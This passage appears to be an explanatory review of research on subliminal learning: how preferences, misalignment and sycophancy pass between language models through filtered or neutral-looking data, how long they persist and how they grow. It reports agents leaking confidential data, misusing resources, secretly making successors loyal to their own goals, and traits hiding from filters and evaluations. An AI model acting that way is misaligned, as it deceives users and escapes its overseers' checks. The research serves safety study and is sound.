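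The signal seems to consist of patterns peculiar to one model, rather than references to owls that the filters missed. Cloud and colleagues checked the data by asking language models to classify it, giving a model examples in its prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and reading many of the examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Better evidence comes from changing the student. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano gave the preference for owls to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, which should also have been able to learn from any overlooked reference to owls.

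The main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a favourite animal is a very simple trait. The misalignment results show that the effect extends beyond such preferences, but not how easily other complex traits would pass from one model to another.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a network far simpler than a language model. Kitkana and Arora repeated that experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The network takes an image and produces 13 numbers. Ten represent the digits 0 to 9, and the other three have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, by training only the ten digit outputs. The student starts with the same parameters as the teacher did. It receives only random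 noise as input and learns to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs.

The student never trained on a picture of a digit or on any output that represents one, yet it classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

This is possible because all 13 outputs depend on the same inner layers. When the teacher learned to read digits, those layers changed, and the three meaningless outputs changed with them. Training the student to match those three outputs changed its inner layers in a similar way.

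Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the changes should be similar. Models are trained by gradient descent, and each step changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The theorem applies to a teacher and student that start with identical parameters. If the teacher takes one sufficiently small step to learn a trait, one small step of training on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student in the opposite direction, and will normally move it closer to the teacher. This holds whatever inputs the student trains on.

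The reasoning is easiest to follow when the error is the squared difference between the two models' outputs, a case that Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through for the digit experiment. Let *d* be the change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher. Let *J* be a table showing how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. For a small *d*, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One step of gradient descent then changes the student's parameters by

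*s* = η*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step and *J*<sup>T</sup> is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether *s* and *d* point in similar directions, multiply them together as vectors:

*d* · *s* = η|*Jd*|².

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. The student moves at least partly in the same direction unless *Jd* is zero, which would mean that the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs used for training. Because *d* improved the teacher's performance on the trait, a small step partly in that direction will improve the student's too. The argument holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait.

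The identical starting parameters are essential because, without them, the student's outputs would differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and the same change in parameters would affect the two models differently. The steps must also be small because *J* itself changes as the parameters move, so *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local statement about what happens near the starting point. As the teacher moves further away, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change. The theorem also gives only a direction, so it cannot predict whether a student will name owls 15% of the time or 60%.

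Kitkana and Arora tested whether the theorem's mechanism still holds over the many steps of real training. At each step they compared the change that would help the student match the meaningless outputs with the change that would help it recognise digits. The two changes pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps. The similarity averaged only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but it added up. When they removed the shared part from each step, the student's accuracy at recognising digits fell to 10.14%, about the level of guessing, while it still matched the meaningless outputs just as well. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in this small network. To use this removal as a remedy, however, a developer would need to know which trait to remove.

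### Limits of the effect

The language-model experiments mostly agree with the theorem that a shared starting point matters. In these experiments, the starting point is the base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning. Numbers generated by one GPT model generally did not influence a different one. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained from the same earlier version. The *Nature* version of the work therefore says that the base models must be the same "(or behaviourally matched)".

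That requirement now looks too strict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* used versions of Pythia, a small open model, whose developers had varied the initial random parameters and the order of the training data. In the tests with number lists, when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models shared initial parameters but had read the data in a different order, 47% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 6 points. When they shared neither, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. That paper and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) both found that preferences can also pass between different model families, although the effect is usually much weaker with number data.

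In the Pythia experiments, a good teacher was not necessarily a good student. One version saved partway through pre-training passed on preferences well but acquired them poorly. Swapping the roles of two models could greatly change how much of a preference passed between them. A transfer rate for a trait would therefore be misleading without the names of both models, just as D4's bioconcentration factor means little without the species of fish.

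Researchers disagree more about whether subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper alternative to full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, while LoRA leaves them fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on the "rank". Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also reports no effect from full fine-tuning in any of three models. If that were generally true, the effect would matter less for commercial models, since developers can afford to train every parameter.

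Feng's experiments point to a different explanation. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. When Feng chose the best rate for each rank, the low ranks worked well. Full fine-tuning still failed with 10,000 examples, but it succeeded with several hundred thousand and came close to the LoRA results with nearly a million. Repeating examples helped less than adding new ones. At high ranks, 10,000 examples repeated 40 times had less effect than 25,800 different ones repeated twice. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a small Pythia model.

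Subliminal learning therefore does not seem to be an artifact of LoRA, though full fine-tuning needs much more data in the standard experiment. A developer could plausibly use a million examples, since the reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on about 2.3 million. But Feng's examples all came from one teacher with one strong preference. A commercial dataset mixes text from several models with human-written text, which would probably dilute the signal.

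Transfer is also limited by its dependence on the system prompt. In another of the wolf experiments, Nief and colleagues trained a student with Qwen's usual system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. For cats and eagles, they recovered most of the effect by switching on the LoRA parameters only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

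Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. This is reassuring about accidental transfer, because a company that uses its own system prompt may never see the trait. But an evaluator who tests with a different prompt from the one used in training could also miss a trait that users would encounter every day.

### What carries the trait

Nobody has fully explained how training on a list of numbers can make a model prefer owls. Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation, token entanglement, which Blank and colleagues summarise. A model's parameters link its tokens in accidental ways, so training that makes one number more likely may also make "owl" more likely. A teacher that prefers owls would then use the numbers linked to "owl", and a student that learned those numbers would also acquire the preference.

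Token entanglement cannot be the whole explanation. Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the data, and the preference still passed to the student. Blank and colleagues add that a student trained to like cats does not name the cat when asked for its least favourite animal. If training had merely made the word "cat" more likely, it should have appeared in that answer too.

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens, the few points in a list where a teacher with a different trait, such as a love of cats instead of owls, would have produced a different next number. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that most of the transfer disappeared when the researchers excluded those points from training. Feng suggests that this may be why new examples work better than repeated ones, since each new list may contain new divergence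 tokens. A developer could in principle filter out these tokens, but finding them requires a comparison with teachers that have other traits, so the developer must already suspect which trait to look for.

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation of what the student learns from such data. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations. Blank and colleagues calculated the average change that a system prompt about loving cats made to the teacher's activations, and treated it as a steering vector.

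They then removed the vector from the teacher's activations but left the system prompt in place, and the resulting numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When they removed the system prompt and added the vector, the numbers passed on the preference again. Fine-tuning had also created a closely matching vector in the student, and cancelling it removed over half of the student's preference.

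The explanation is that the cat vector makes a model favour cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers the model picks. A student can learn to predict those numbers by acquiring the same vector, which makes it favour cats too. If the student were a different model, a cat vector would have different side effects in it, so learning to predict the numbers would not lead it to acquire one.

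This account also predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in each of three models. In Qwen, students mostly learned the preferences that a steering vector could produce directly. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the training had any effect. A screen could use such a test as a quick first check, like the octanol test for chemicals, but it could miss some traits. Although the vector worked well for peacocks, the Qwen student had not learned that preference after two passes through the data and did so only after ten.

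The steering-vector account has the strongest experimental support of these explanations, but Blank and colleagues say that the vector does not account for the whole effect. They also believed that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimizer, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer without an adaptive optimizer.

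The signal may also take different forms in different models. In the same paper, researchers replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched the frequencies of the original numbers but had no meaningful order. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in a version of OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had shuffled numbers between lists in GPT-4.1 nano and lost most of the effect. Another study, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), strengthened the effect by adding random noise to the parameters that teacher and student shared. This result fits the idea that accidental connections inside a model carry the trait, and suggests that no single filter would work for every model.

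### Records of agents at work

Lists of numbers are unusual training data. Dixit's experiment used records of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools, which are closer to what developers need. Each record contained an instruction followed by a series of commands and their results, such as commands to fetch students' work, analyse the marks and write a report.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote about 1,000 records in which the agent also did something harmful, such as stopping another program, lowering its priority or using a resource without permission. Dixit then had Gemini delete every harmful step to make a second dataset. For comparison, Gemini also wrote records that were benign from the start, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote another benign set from the same tasks and instructions. The last control was ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples.

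Dixit fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset, then ran each resulting model 1,000 times through a test scenario in which an agent can leak confidential information.

| Training data | Rate of leaking |
|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | 4.6% |
| Gemini's records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Gemini's records, benign from the start | 15.5% |
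| Claude's records, benign from the start | 11.0% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the intention behind the records had spread through the whole text, so deleting individual steps could not remove it.

The controls suggest that this explains only part of the increase. More than half of the increase also occurred with Gemini's benign records. Some of that may come from fine-tuning on tool use in general, since ToolACE also produced a smaller increase. The difference in effect between Gemini's and Claude's benign records is modest, but it remained when Dixit used Gemini instead of Claude to judge the results. So which model writes the data may affect the student's behaviour even when the instructions are harmless.

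The remaining gap, between 15.5% for the benign records and 24.6% for the cleaned ones, is the evidence that harmful intention left a trace. It is less clear that the trace was invisible. Dixit found nothing suspicious in the tools' names, but the cleaned records used tools in different proportions from the originals, and deleting steps may have left other oddities, so a better filter might still catch the trace. Dixit leaves open whether the trait passed through word choice or the order of actions. The theorem about shared starting points does little to explain the result, because Gemini wrote the data and Llama learned from it.

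The effect was also narrow. The blackmail rate, which Dixit measured in a similar scenario, stayed below 3% for every model, and none of the models schemed against its developers in a separate set of tests. All the fine-tuned models did worse on general safety benchmarks by similar amounts, so those benchmarks would not have shown which dataset made leaking most likely.

All of these results come from one student model of one size, trained with LoRA on records that contained no written reasoning. The leaking test also used a single prompt. Running it 1,000 times reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers but does not test other wordings. In the wolf experiments, changing the name in the system prompt was enough to move the result from 98% to 1%.

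## Persistence: how long a trait lasts

REACH has separate half-life limits for water, sediment and soil because the same chemical can break down quickly in one and slowly in another. How long a trait lasts similarly depends on what the developer does with the model and its training data. Training the same model further may weaken the trait. If the model's output is used to train a successor, whose output trains another, the trait may fade over successive models. If the model or its training data is simply stored on a server, the trait does not weaken. A persistence criterion for traits would need a separate test for each of these three cases.

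### Later training of the same model

Pre-training data contains a lot of text about AI, including stories and research about AI systems that turn on people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave worse, and whether the effect outlasts later training. The study compared models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Others were also trained on synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. When the researchers added these documents throughout training, they made up about 1% of the text.

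The test consisted of 2,671 scenarios, each with two actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's goals. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference optimisation. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI | Before later training | After, no system prompt | After, told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
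|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Badly behaved AI added after midtraining | 74% | 46% | 43% |

Good behaviour persisted more than bad behaviour. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI started 36 percentage points better than the one trained on ordinary text, and was still at least 22 points better after identical later training, whichever system prompt the researchers used. Models given documents about badly behaved AI late in their initial training started 22 and 29 points worse than the ordinary model and ended 6 to 11 points worse. When those documents appeared throughout initial training, the model finished better than the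 ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

The experiment is limited because the researchers trained each model only once and wrote the documents to match the test scenarios, although the good behaviour also lasted on 1,503 scenarios with no matching documents. The later training included safety examples, but these were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, so training aimed at the tested behaviour might have erased more of the difference. The later training also left out reinforcement learning. A Google DeepMind team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pre-training and fine-tuning rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning, but it warns against assuming the same of other model families.

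Traits that a model acquires in fine-tuning can be much more fragile. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, with the aim of making it less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. One released version had only been fine-tuned on answers written by Claude, while another had first been trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) then fine-tuned both versions on the model's own answers to ordinary questions. At the worst point, the first version had lost 88% of the improvement in its behaviour and the second had lost 39%. These are single runs, but the difference is large, and the further fine-tuning was not intended to remove the trait.

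How strong a trait is right after training is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the same is true of capabilities, because two training methods can produce equally good models that diverge substantially after further fine-tuning.

How persistent a trait appears also depends on the comparison model. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports on models trained to stop following certain cues in their prompts. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the Gemma models (Google's open models) had lost between 19% and 45% of the improvement. But a model without the cue training also followed cues more after the same fine-tuning, and once the researchers subtracted that increase, they could not distinguish any of the Gemma losses from chance.

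### An owl preference over ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how long a trait lasts across model generations. They made a teacher by fine-tuning a copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 90 answers that all mentioned owls. As in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the teacher then continued 30,000 lists of numbers, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers that passed a numbers-only filter. They trained the next fresh copy on that student's numbers, and repeated the process up to generation ten. Only the teacher trained on text about owls, so the preference for owls had to pass subliminally.

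They ran three such chains and measured each generation in two ways, using the same 20 questions about choosing an animal. The first was a keyword screen, which gave the share of answers that mentioned an owl. Mentioning an owl does not necessarily mean preferring one, so a human annotator checked 340 answers and agreed with the screen on all of them.

The second was a probe of the model's activations. Fine-tuning on owl text had shifted the teachers' activations in a particular direction, *v*. For each question, the probe measures how far a student has moved from the original model in that direction:

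reading = *v* · (*h*<sub>student</sub> − *h*<sub>original</sub>),

where *h* is the list of activations at the end of the question. Each chain's *v* came from the teachers of the other two chains, so the researchers never judged a student by its own teacher.

| | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention an owl | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Probe reading, relative to the teacher | 100% | about 75% | 57.5% |

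The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. At generation ten, the rates in the three chains were 20%, 18% and 25%, so the preference had weakened in all three but had not disappeared.

Vo and colleagues also ran two control chains. In one, the first set of numbers came from a model without any owl training, and the probe stayed close to zero. In the other, the teacher preferred owls but mostly answered the number prompts in words. Only 444 of its 30,000 answers passed the filter, and the preference died out, apparently for lack of data. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 lists, its students mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for the full dataset and 2.5% for the original model (on an older set of questions).

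Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers based on how much of their data passed the filter, which complicates the main result. They had trained eight teachers that differed only in random seed. All eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of their data that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Vo and colleagues therefore say that their decay rates describe these three chains and not a typical teacher. The chain they had fixed in advance did about as well as the other two, which is somewhat reassuring. But the filter removed about 98% of the data from two of the eight teachers, which would probably not have passed on the trait at all.

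Other researchers have found the first step even less reliable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports 25 attempts to pass on a preference, using five models. Fewer than a fifth of the attempts worked well enough to measure, and the researchers dropped subliminal learning from their study. The three owl chains therefore show how long a preference can last once it gets through the first step, which many preferences may not do.

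### Calculating the half-life

A half-life is a good summary when something shrinks by the same proportion in every period. If a trait's rate is multiplied by *r* in each generation, its half-life is ln 0.5 ÷ ln *r*. Between generations one and ten of the owl chains, the rate fell from 55.6% to 21.1% in nine steps, so

*r* = (21.1 ÷ 55.6)<sup>1/9</sup> ≈ 0.898.

That is a loss of about 10% per generation and a half-life of about 6.4 generations. Calculated the same way, the half-lives of the individual chains range from 5.4 to 7.9 generations.

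But the loss was far from constant. The first step alone removed 44% of the teacher's rate, and the decline then slowed.

| Part of the chain | Average loss per generation | Half-life in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher to generation 1 | 44% | 1.2 |
| Generations 1 to 5 | 14% | 4.6 |
| Generations 5 to 10 | 7% | 9.5 |

No single half-life describes the chain. The first step also differs from the rest, because the teacher learned from text about owls and every later model learned from numbers. A screen should report the loss at the first step separately and calculate the half-life from generation one onwards. Averaging over the whole chain would include the large initial loss and make the remaining trait look less durable than it is.

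Extrapolating beyond generation ten is also risky. If the rate kept falling by 10% a generation, it would be about 2.5% by generation thirty. But Vo and colleagues found that a curve leveling off at 23% fits the data slightly better, and on that curve the preference would never disappear. The data are insufficient to determine which curve is right, because each pooled rate comes from only 180 answers and the fitted 23% floor is slightly above the last measurement.

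A half-life measured in generations also has no fixed length in calendar time. If a developer trained a new model on the last one's output every three months, 6.4 generations would take a little over a year and a half, but at one model a year they would take more than six years.

### When a trait is present but does not show

All these measurements used Qwen's default system prompt, which was also present during training. When Vo and colleagues removed it, none of the generation-ten students mentioned an owl in any of their 180 answers. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers, so the questions could bring out the preference. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the students mentioned owls in 3 of 180 answers. The wolf experiments of Nief and colleagues had shown a similar dependence on the prompt after a single step.

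The probe, by contrast, gave a positive reading for every question in all three chains when there was no system prompt. These readings were about 30% as high as with the default prompt.

The researchers then checked whether what remained inside the students could still produce the behaviour. They used the average difference in activations between each generation-ten student and the original model as a steering vector for the original model. Steered this way, with no system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, although the students themselves had mentioned none. When the vector came from students in the control chains, the model never mentioned owls. The intervention was very strong, with the vector almost as large as the activations. The result shows that the students still contained enough to produce the preference, but not that the preference would return by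 itself.

A regulator has to decide which measurement to base a trait's half-life on. Behaviour is the better basis, because users encounter it and an outside tester can measure it without access to the model's internals. But a result of zero under one system prompt is weak evidence that the trait has gone. The tester should try several realistic system prompts, including the one the developer used in training, and use the highest rate at which the trait appears.

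The probe has larger problems as the main measurement. It requires the teachers or other models known to have the trait, and a regulator will often have neither. It can also give false alarms. With the default system prompt, its reading for the chain in which the preference had died out was 15% to 18% of the teacher's. Vo and colleagues tried a substitute that needs no teacher, based on the difference between owl questions and dolphin questions. It was positive at generation ten, but so was a decoy built from two sets of dolphin questions.

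Other tools may be better at finding a trait that nobody has named in advance. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its activations, and that simple tools can recover the subject from them. For now, a positive internal reading seems most useful as a reason to test behaviour more widely, much as a high octanol-water partition coefficient leads to a test in fish.

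Vo and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether a model that never shows a trait can still pass it on. If it can, a half-life based on behaviour will be too short, and a lineage that appears clean could produce a model that shows the trait again.

### Seven traits over repeated rounds

An owl preference passed through numbers is an unusual case. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied traits that were visible in the training text. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave each model one of seven traits: a mystical, gushing tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misalignment, cynicism about human nature, and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. Each model then answered requests for advice, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the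 answers. Another model, GPT-4o mini, scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

The traits mostly faded or held steady, but the results depended a lot on the amount of data. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in one set of runs the trait lasted for at least 20 rounds. With only a few dozen answers, small changes could determine whether a trait grew or faded. In one set-up, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth round when that model had trained on 26.

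Bliss has no measurable half-life in the larger runs because its score did not fall. It probably outlasted the owl preference because each new model could copy the tone directly from the answers, whereas Vo and colleagues filtered out everything except numbers from the owl data. If so, traits that are easy to see in the data may also persist longer, unless somebody filters them out.

Traits rarely grew in this kind of training. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's. When the models wrote free-standing documents instead of answering questions, traits were amplified in 12 of 270 runs, and growth generally came with less coherent writing. The exception was preference optimisation, where traits often grew when each round continued from the previous model but mostly did not when each round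 began again from the original model.

Roe and colleagues used small datasets, models from two families and only 12 test questions per trait. In both their main experiments and the owl chains, each generation started from the original model and trained only on the previous generation's output. Neither study shows how long a trait lasts in the mixed datasets that commercial developers use.

### Datasets and weights that do not decay

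The traits in a dataset's text last as long as somebody keeps the file. Tice and colleagues published their synthetic documents, about 11 billion tokens describing both well-behaved and badly behaved AI, along with the models they trained. A developer who downloads the documents in ten years will get the same text. The prompts that Llama 3.1 rewrote for the Big-Math dataset will also stay the same, however often Meta replaces Llama.

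Released weights (a model's stored parameters) last in the same way. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service but can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. Weights can also spread a trait more easily than a dataset can, because they can generate any amount of new text.

An old source can maintain a trait that would otherwise fade. Suppose a lineage loses 10% of a trait in each generation, but an archived dataset in every training run adds 2 percentage points. The trait's rate will settle where the loss equals the addition, at 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20%. Cousins and colleagues reason the same way about a chemical that people keep releasing. The calculation assumes that contributions from different sources add up, which may well be wrong for traits, and Vo and colleagues list the mixing of sources as an open question. Still, a short half-life in a closed experiment would give little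 assurance that a trait will fade if developers keep reusing the same data.

### Whether developers can train a trait away

Probably the best argument against treating traits as persistent at all is that a developer can deliberately retrain a model to change them, while a polluted lake has no equivalent remedy. The impermanence training lost most of its effect after fine-tuning that wasn't even directed at it. Deliberate training can also improve behaviour broadly. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of tests, including in subjects the training didn't cover. The gains held up when people or programs tried to provoke bad behaviour, though this doesn't test whether they would survive further training.

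By contrast, *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, much more capable ones. It describes four kinds of inertia.

Direct inertia occurs when behaviour passes from one model to the next without anybody choosing it, through synthetic data or what people write online about existing models. Institutional inertia arises inside a company because changing a model's intended behaviour means getting lawyers, engineers and managers to agree again, and perhaps rebuilding a training process designed around the old version. The current behaviour has also been through billions of conversations, so its faults are better known than a replacement's.

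User-and-developer inertia comes from customers. People get used to a model's manner, which according to Forethought is why OpenAI found it hard to drop GPT-4o. Companies also write software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. Norm-setting inertia comes from the wider public. If people expect models to be politically impartial, a company that makes its model partisan will face protests and may lose customers. Norm-setting inertia would mostly protect traits worth keeping.

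Only direct inertia resembles a chemical's persistence. The other three are reasons people might leave a trait in place even if they could remove it, and are more like the exemptions governments add when they list a chemical. Those reasons could still keep a trait going for years, but measuring its half-life in a laboratory would not detect them.

Forethought concedes that direct inertia is probably easy to overcome for "easily-noticed and well-scoped behaviors", because a developer can write training data against them. A verbal tic such as GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins fits this description. Forethought expects more trouble with abstract attitudes and goals, which might be hard to change quickly from one model to the next. It supports this with arguments and a few experiments, but does not measure the effect and says its size is hard to judge.

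The owl chains suggest that a trait can also be hard to notice, and a developer can't train against a trait it hasn't noticed. A developer who tested the generation-ten students without a system prompt would have found nothing to correct. Training may also stop a behaviour in the tested settings but leave it intact in others, so the developer would need to repeat the tests under different prompts and after each later round of training.

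A persistence test is useful even if developers can correct a trait. Chemical regulators measure how long a substance lasts if nobody cleans it up, and consider the available controls separately. A trait's half-life should likewise be measured under ordinary training that takes no special steps against the trait. Regulators would then consider how easily a developer could remove it when deciding what to do.

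## Amplification: when a trait grows stronger

A trait can grow as it passes between models, much as a chemical can build up in an animal. A student model may flatter users more than its teacher did, or a new release may overuse a word more than the previous release did. The amplification factor measures this growth as the trait's rate in the trained model divided by its rate in a named comparison model. A factor of 2 means the trait is twice as common in the trained model, and a factor below 1 means it is less common.

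### Choosing the comparison model

The denominator of a bioconcentration factor is always the concentration in the surrounding water. For a trait, the denominator could reasonably be its strength in any of several models, and the choice of model can determine whether the trait appears to grow or shrink.

The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3, for example, had a sycophantic agreement rate of 31.6% just after preference optimisation, as measured in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The table compares that rate with those of four other models on the same test.

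| Comparison model | Its rate | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| The student before preference optimisation | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, a teacher that wrote preferred answers | 13.6% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, a teacher that wrote rejected answers | 0.6% | about 50 |
| OLMo 2 7B, the previous release | 46.4% | 0.7 |

Preference optimisation made the model two and a half times as sycophantic, but users switching from OLMo 2 would have found the new model less sycophantic. Comparing the model with the student before training isolates the effect of one training stage, which a developer needs to find a cause. Comparing it with the teacher shows whether a trait grows as it passes between models, and is the closest analogue to bioaccumulation. Comparing it with the previous release shows what changed for users. A single threshold for the amplification factor would be meaningless unless the rule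 also named the comparison model.

The factor also depends on the test. The rates above come from challenges such as "Are you sure?", which dispute an answer without suggesting another. Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges that named a specific wrong answer. Olmo 3 gave way to those 97.5% of the time before preference optimisation and 96.7% afterwards, a factor of 0.99. A tester who used only those challenges would have missed the effect, because the rate was already too close to 100% to rise much.

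A rate cannot exceed 100%, so a trait that starts at 12.5% can grow at most eightfold, and the thresholds of 2,000 and 5,000 used for fish have no counterpart here. When the starting rate is near zero, small changes produce very large factors. The original Qwen model in the owl experiments never mentioned an owl in 300 answers, so a growth factor can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero. It is safer to report the change in percentage points as well.

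### Sycophancy from neutral-looking answers

Blank and colleagues used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They kept only questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly, which favoured fairly simple questions. They then challenged each answer in 11 different ways.

The chat version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 260,000 preference pairs. For 125,000 of them, the answers came from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, as they did for the reasoning version. For another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those written by a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations.

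Sycophantic agreement rose from 12% to 32% during this stage and was 33% after the reinforcement learning that followed. To find the source, Blank and colleagues trained on each large group of pairs separately. The GPT-4.1 pairs alone raised the rate to 21%, while the Qwen pairs raised it higher than the full dataset had.

They then trained 15 more students, each on a different pair of teachers from the same model family, and predicted each student's rate from

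ln(*s*<sub>C</sub> ÷ *s*<sub>R</sub>),

where *s*<sub>C</sub> is the sycophancy rate of the teacher that wrote the preferred (chosen) answers and *s*<sub>R</sub> is the rate of the teacher that wrote the rejected ones.

The formula follows from direct preference optimisation, which is equivalent to giving each answer *y* a reward of β ln(π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) ÷ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)), where π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. If one teacher wrote every preferred answer and another wrote every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the first teacher's probability of writing *y* divided by the second's. Training therefore favours whatever the first teacher does more often than the second. The ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy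 rates approximates this difference for sycophancy.

The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation between students (*R*² = 0.76). These are some of the pairs:

| Teacher of preferred answers (its rate) | Teacher of rejected answers (its rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
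| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

(For the original pair in the top row, the paper's main text gives 35% and its full results give 38.1%.)

Qwen3-14B rarely gave way, but the student trained on its preferred answers was almost seven times as sycophantic. OLMo 2 7B gave way nearly half the time, but its student was much less sycophantic because the teacher that wrote the rejected answers was sycophantic too. A developer who checked only the teacher of the preferred answers would have ranked these two datasets in the wrong order.

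The student might have become more sycophantic because it learned to resemble a more capable model, and capable models happen to be more sycophantic. The OLMo 2 pairs allow a rough check because their smaller model is the more sycophantic one. The student's sycophancy rate was higher when the smaller model wrote the preferred answers, so it followed the teachers' sycophancy rather than their size. However, the difference is only six points and comes from one pair of models.

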